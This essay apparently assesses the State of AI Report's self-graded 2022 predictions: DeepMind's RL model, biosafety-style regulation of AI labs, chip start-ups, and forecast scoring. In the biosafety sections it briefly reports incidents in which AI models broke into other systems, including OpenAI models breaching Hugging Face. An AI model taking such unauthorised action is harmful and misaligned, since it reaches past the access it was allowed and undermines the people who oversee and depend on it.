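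If each company really had a million users, either would pass the threshold alone if one in ten of its users were a developer. The prediction was about "tools" in the plural, so one could also add the two companies' users together, and then 5% would be enough if few people used both. These shares are plausible for new products that programmers were eager to try, but they are guesses. Neither slide 10 nor the State of AI Report's running scorecard gives a number of developers.

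The user figures are the companies' own claims, and a total "since launch" includes people who tried a voice only once.

Free music models might have provided better evidence. Slide 58 covers several, including Meta's MusicGen and Riffusion, which makes music by generating images of sound. Programmers are a natural audience for such models, and download counts would have given a rough idea of how many used them. Benaich's team cited downloads for Llama 2 on slide 19 but gave none for the audio models.

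The prediction may well have come true, but Benaich and Hogarth chose a measure that companies rarely publish, and the team then replaced it with one that was easier to find and much easier to satisfy. It would have been honest to grade the prediction as a probable hit.

### Gato and the missing RL model

The first prediction was that DeepMind would train a multimodal RL model with 10 billion parameters, an order of magnitude larger than Gato. Benaich's team graded it a miss because there had been "no publicly disclosed research along these lines".

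*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a network that can hold a conversation, caption images, play video games and move a robot arm. It was trained on 604 tasks, with text, images, sensor readings and actions all turned into sequences of tokens. Much like a language model, Gato learned to predict what came next in each sequence. Only its predictions of text and actions counted towards the loss, so it did not have to learn to predict images.

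This is imitation of recorded examples rather than RL, which learns by trial and error. Benaich and Hogarth knew that Gato had learned this way. They noted on slide 9 of the 2022 deck that it "is not trained with RL", and on slide 40 they described its training as fully supervised. But on slide 108 they predicted an "RL model" and gave its size relative to Gato's.

The State of AI Report may have used "RL model" loosely to mean any model that acts in games or controls robots, because RL researchers often work on such tasks. Its size comparison was also loose, since Gato has 1.2 billion parameters and a model with 10 billion would be 8.3 times as large, not 10 times.

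On the loose reading, Google had several candidates, and the 2023 deck describes them on slides 44 to 46:

- PaLM-E has 562 billion parameters, about 470 times as many as Gato. It combines a language model of 540 billion parameters with an image model of 22 billion, takes in text, images and the state of a robot, and can direct a robot arm in real time.
- RT-2 has up to 55 billion parameters, about 46 times as many as Gato. Its developers represented robot movements as tokens and fine-tuned models that already handled images and text to produce them.
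- RoboCat builds directly on Gato. It learns a new task from 100 to 1,000 demonstrations, then practises and produces more data for its next round of training. The deck gives no parameter count for it.

RT-2 comes closest to fulfilling the prediction, since it was multimodal, came from Google DeepMind and had far more than 10 billion parameters. PaLM-E was larger, but Google published it in March 2023, the month before merging its Brain team with DeepMind.

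PaLM-E, RT-2 and RoboCat did not learn mainly by reinforcement learning. PaLM-E and RT-2 learned to predict tokens from existing data. RoboCat's practice sounds like trial and error, but the only training method given for it on slide 46 is behaviour cloning, which means copying demonstrations.

The miss is therefore correct on the wording of the prediction, but "no publicly disclosed research along these lines" is a poor explanation. Google had published closely related research on RT-2, a model several times the predicted size that was trained with a different method. The entry would have told readers more about how the prediction failed if it had named RT-2 and explained why it did not count.

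Benaich's team also applied different standards of proof to its two predictions about training. It graded the prediction about an RL model a miss because no public research described one, although DeepMind could have trained one without publishing it, just as OpenAI had trained GPT-4 in secret. But it graded the third prediction, about training data, a hit based on leaked figures for GPT-4. If the team had required published figures in both cases, the third prediction could not have been a hit in October 2023.

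Google DeepMind has since moved much of this work to Gemini, its family of multimodal models, which its robot models and general-purpose agents now build on. The State of AI Report's 2026 grades list Gemini Co-Scientist among the agents with reported scientific discoveries that year, though experts did not broadly agree on how significant the discoveries were. Google trains Gemini partly by RL, so the latest models fit the first prediction's description fairly well, but the company does not publish the parameter counts of its largest ones.

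## Predictions graded on events that did not happen, and how the authors explained their misses

Besides the prediction about the DeepMind model, Benaich's team graded two others as misses, one about biosafety-style regulation and one about a failing chip start-up. The team could check both against public events, without relying on leaks or user counts. Both were closer to right than their grades suggest, since two US senators had proposed licences for AI developers about five weeks before the grading, and one well-known chip start-up had run out of money.

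### Regulating AGI labs like biosafety labs

The seventh prediction was that an elected politician in the UK, US or EU would back "a proposal to regulate AGI Labs like Biosafety Labs". Benaich's team wrote on slide 10 of the 2023 deck that calls for regulation had grown, but there was "no backing for BSL [biosafety level] yet".

These four levels match a laboratory's precautions to the danger of the pathogens it handles. You On AI Encyclopedia's *Biosafety Levels* describes the first as covering agents that do not make healthy adults ill, for which standard laboratory practice is enough. The second adds protective clothing and safety cabinets. The third is for agents that can cause serious disease when inhaled and requires controlled access. The fourth is for the deadliest pathogens, and staff usually work in sealed suits.

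*Biosafety Regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI* notes that the US manual setting out the precautions is only advisory. Binding rules come from the separate Federal Select Agent Program, which *Catching bugs* examines as a possible model for AI. Anyone who works with a listed pathogen or toxin must register with one of two federal agencies, which amounts to getting a licence, and must accept inspections.

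Benaich and Hogarth did not say which of these they had in mind. Copying the levels would mean stricter security and containment for models with more dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. Copying the Select Agent Program would require a company to register before training such a model and then let inspectors in. A full proposal would presumably do both.

### The debate in 2023

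Politicians had many chances to take up the idea. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. According to slide 141, 30,000 people signed the call. The leaders of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI later signed a milder 22-word statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman toured the world in May and June and proposed licences for powerful models and independent audits. The UK government funded Hogarth's taskforce and secured early access to the three companies' most advanced models.

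In July, a US Senate subcommittee questioned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might supply the missing steps in making biological weapons. Bengio asked for a licensing system.

Slide 142 gives the sceptics' replies. François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, said that no existing model or technique could threaten humanity with extinction, even if scaled up much further. The investor Marc Andreessen asked what evidence would falsify the hypothesis. Yann LeCun of Meta thought it premature to discuss making AI safe before anyone had a design for even "dog-level AI". Researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute objected that talk of extinction distracted from present harms, such as the exploitation of workers.

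Andreessen's question raises a difficulty for the biosafety comparison. Regulators can assign a virus to a level because doctors have seen what it does to people. Nobody had comparable evidence about AI models in 2023, and Amodei himself told the senators that the science of testing them was in its infancy, so a regulator could have written four levels into law without knowing which models belonged in each.

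People who wanted strict rules also tended to look outside AI for precedents. On slide 126, Benaich's team listed three bodies proposed as models for a global AI regulator: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which OpenAI favoured, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and the physics laboratory CERN. Russell also used nuclear power as his example of safety standards that had become stricter over time.

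### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

The event closest to fulfilling the prediction was a framework for AI legislation from Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the subcommittee. Inside Privacy (2023) dates its announcement to 8 September. The framework's first goal was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. According to Akin's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), companies would have to register if they developed sophisticated models or models for high-risk uses, and people could sue them for breaking the rules. In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, the Center for AI Policy, a campaign group that supported the plan, gives GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a licence.

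The framework is close to the Select Agent Program in having compulsory registration and a body to enforce the rules. Two elected politicians had backed it before the forecast window closed, and the prediction required only one. The prediction didn't require a bill, so it doesn't matter that the framework was only an outline.

The case against counting this as a hit is that governments also license aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants, so licensing alone does not make a scheme resemble biosafety. Biosafety's containment levels are more distinctive, but none of the framework's five pillars is about containment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the pillars as licensing, liability for harms, national security, transparency and the protection of consumers and children.

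In the same month, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defines AI Safety Levels with stricter precautions for more capable models. Anthropic also promised to halt development if safety measures fall behind. You On AI Encyclopedia calls biosafety levels the direct model for the AI Safety Levels. The senators had proposed licences, but no politician had combined them with levels like Anthropic's.

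A miss is the grade that best fits the prediction's wording. A partial would also have been defensible under the website's later rules, which allow one for the right trend "through the wrong actor". Benaich's team deserves credit for choosing the harsher grade, but it should have mentioned the framework on slide 10 so that readers could judge for themselves.

### What politicians have backed since

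No elected politician in the three jurisdictions seems to have endorsed the biosafety comparison since then. Joe Borelli came close, but he is a former minority leader of the New York City Council who now works for a consultancy. In the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), he likened AI development to experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and described recent incidents in which AI models broke into other systems as AI's own "lab leaks". The virologist Rasmussen (2026), in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, contrasted the two fields, pointing out that virus laboratories have to obey institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules.

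Serving politicians have preferred other comparisons. Senator John Hickenlooper, quoted in November in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026), pointed to the rules for nuclear weapons and new aircraft. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. Gizmodo reported that its penalties would match those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 is probably the bill closest to biosafety in substance. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

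More than 125 UK lawmakers support a campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence as a security threat, according to Fortune (2026). Not all of them would count for the prediction, because the campaign's leader, Luciana Berger, sits in the unelected House of Lords.

Some binding rules now apply to the leading AI companies. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now evaluate general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, though President Trump has ordered his administration to use lawsuits and funding against state AI laws. Neither the EU nor California requires a company to get a licence before training a model.

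Congress has passed nothing comparable. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus there was elusive in September and that Trump still opposed regulation. That month, Hawley was investigating OpenAI over a July incident in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026), OpenAI itself asked for mandatory national rules based on a model's capabilities, with testing standards and independent assessments. Like biosafety levels, such rules would base a developer's duties on how dangerous its model was.

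### Chip start-ups in NVIDIA's shadow

The sixth prediction was that "reality bites" for semiconductor start-ups, and that a high-profile one would shut down or be sold for less than half of its most recent valuation. Benaich's team graded it a miss because there had been "markdowns, but no major shutdowns or depressed acquisitions". A markdown, in which an investor records a lower value for its shares in a company, can signal trouble but is not a shutdown or a sale. The team did not name the companies that were marked down.

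Mythic, a start-up that designs chips that calculate with analogue signals, could have made the prediction come true. In November 2022, one month into the forecast window, the trade press reported that it had run out of cash. Mythic was prominent enough to count, since Benaich and Hogarth had named it in a 2021 prediction as one of five chip start-ups that a larger company might buy. The prediction missed only because Mythic found new investors in time, raising $13 million in March 2023, and carried on.

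Another of those five companies did what the prediction described, but too late. SoftBank bought the British chip designer Graphcore in July 2024, nine months after the window closed. The companies did not publish the price, which press reports put at about $600 million. Investors had valued Graphcore at about $2.8 billion in December 2020:

$600 million ÷ $2.8 billion = 21%.

The reported price could have been twice as high and still have met the condition.

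Benaich and Hogarth were right about NVIDIA's strength. Slide 76 of the 2023 deck shows that AI research papers used NVIDIA's chips 19 times as often as all the alternatives combined. They seem to have been wrong about how this would affect its competitors in the short run. NVIDIA's quarterly data centre revenue rose by 171% in a year, and the cloud company Lambda sold out of a large supply of NVIDIA's newest chips in just over an hour. Customers who could not get enough of these chips had a reason to try other suppliers. Benaich's team reported on slide 73 that G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had agreed to buy up to $900 million of systems from Cerebras, another of the five start-ups.

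The AI boom may therefore have kept some of NVIDIA's challengers alive, but this inference rests on a single large customer. Graphcore went through the same boom and was still sold for a low price. Some start-ups may instead have survived on money they raised before the market turned.

In his review for Air Street Press, Benaich admitted that he and his co-authors had "repeatedly predicted the demise of some of these start-ups" and that the consolidation they expected had not happened "… yet". The 2024 edition predicted instead that challengers would fail to significantly weaken NVIDIA's position, and the following year's team graded that prediction correct.

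### "Timing, more than direction"

The State of AI Report's website now gives a general explanation of the misses: "Timing, more than direction." Its first example is a 2018 prediction, which came true about three years late, that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the US-China trade war. The website also mentions errors from underestimating investors' enthusiasm, as with humanoid robots, and from expecting the right trend from the wrong company, as with Apple and AI that runs on phones.

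Timing explains the chip miss well. It does not explain the DeepMind miss, because Google had already published large multimodal models within the prediction window and had trained them by a different method. Timing only partly explains the biosafety miss, because support for strict regulation has grown as Benaich and Hogarth expected, but three years later politicians still compare AI to bombs and aeroplanes. A better explanation for the DeepMind and biosafety misses is that Benaich and Hogarth predicted a general trend correctly but added a detail that turned out wrong.

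Blaming a miss on timing can also excuse too much, because many predictions come true eventually. At least one well-known chip start-up, for example, was almost bound to fail at some point. The website acknowledges this, stating that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast".

Hogarth and Benaich were less strict in their "better late than never!" regrading of 2022:

| Prediction | New grade | Evidence on slide 10 of the 2022 deck |
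|---|---|---|
| 2018: Access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies becomes part of the US–China trade war | Yes | The US CHIPS Act stops companies it subsidises from expanding in China |
| 2018: A government in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, blocks a US or Chinese technology company from buying a leading machine learning company | Yes | The UK and others blocked NVIDIA's purchase of Arm |
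| 2019: A major AI company substantially changes its governance | Yes | Anthropic set itself up as a public benefit corporation |
| 2020: Facebook makes a major breakthrough in augmented and virtual reality | Sort of | A software tool that Meta had not yet applied to either |
| 2020: Chinese and European defence start-ups raise over $100 million | Yes | Helsing raised $100 million |
| 2020: NVIDIA does not complete its purchase of Arm | Yes | The deal was formally cancelled |

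Some of this evidence is weak even if the deadlines are ignored. The failed Arm deal is counted twice. Anthropic was a new company and had no earlier governance model to change. Helsing is a single German company, and the $100 million cited does not meet the prediction of over $100 million. Hogarth was an investor in both Anthropic and Helsing.

### The record and the limits of self-grading

By the 2026 edition, the authors had graded 69 predictions as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses:

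strict hit rate: 33 ÷ 69 = 48%

half-credit rate: (33 + 6.5) ÷ 69 = 57%.

The 2022 list scored 61% on the second measure and ranks third of eight. The most recent list did much worse, with two hits, five partials and three misses. The first 59 predictions had produced only eight partials, so the score now depends more on partials, the grade that leaves the most room for judgement.

The authors analysed the first 59 predictions and concluded that they had forecast technical progress and the behaviour of AI companies better than deals and government decisions. The 2022 list departs from this pattern in two ways. Its prediction of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is the only hit among four predictions that the website files under investment, and its biosafety prediction is the only full miss filed under policy in any year.

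The authors write the predictions, choose the evidence and decide how to interpret the wording. Under their own rules, they never edit a prediction's wording after publication. The State of AI Report's running scorecard breaks this rule by listing the 2023 prediction about a chip acquisition in the looser wording under which it was graded a hit, although the change is disclosed in a note beside the grade. If that prediction were graded a miss, the success rate for the eight hardware predictions in the same analysis, counting partial successes as half, would fall from 44% to 31%.

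The authors reasonably reply to such criticism that they publish a reason with every grade, so a reader who finds one too generous can dispute it. They also say that their results shouldn't be compared with a coin flip, because most of their predictions concern unlikely events, and that "predicting that nothing unusual happens would score well and say nothing".

This is mostly fair, but several of the State of AI Report's correct predictions were that little would change. The 2019 report predicted that self-driving technology would remain largely in research and development, the 2023 report predicted limited progress on global AI governance, and the 2024 report predicted that NVIDIA would keep its lead. All nine predictions in the 2022 report required something new to happen, which makes its score more impressive.

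### Forecasts without probabilities

How impressive five hits out of nine is depends on how likely the events were, and Benaich and Hogarth never gave probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, so checking calibration requires the forecaster's probabilities. Five hits would mean that Benaich and Hogarth had been too cautious if they thought each event had a 30% chance (2.7 expected hits), but too confident if they thought each had an 80% chance (7.2 expected hits).

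Probabilities would also show how bad each miss was. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The scorecard would have recorded a miss for both a forecaster who gave the biosafety proposal a 10% chance and one who gave it 90%. When the proposal failed to appear, their Brier scores would have been 0.01 and 0.81.

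A survey of 421 people who made forecasts about AI in 2025 shows what this makes possible. According to Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the results, the median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 65% for models acting autonomously. All three happened:

(0.16 + 0.49 + 0.12) ÷ 3 = 0.26.

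On these questions, the median forecaster did no better than someone who answered 50% every time, who would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but forecasters in the survey also estimated quantities, which show the size of an error. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.
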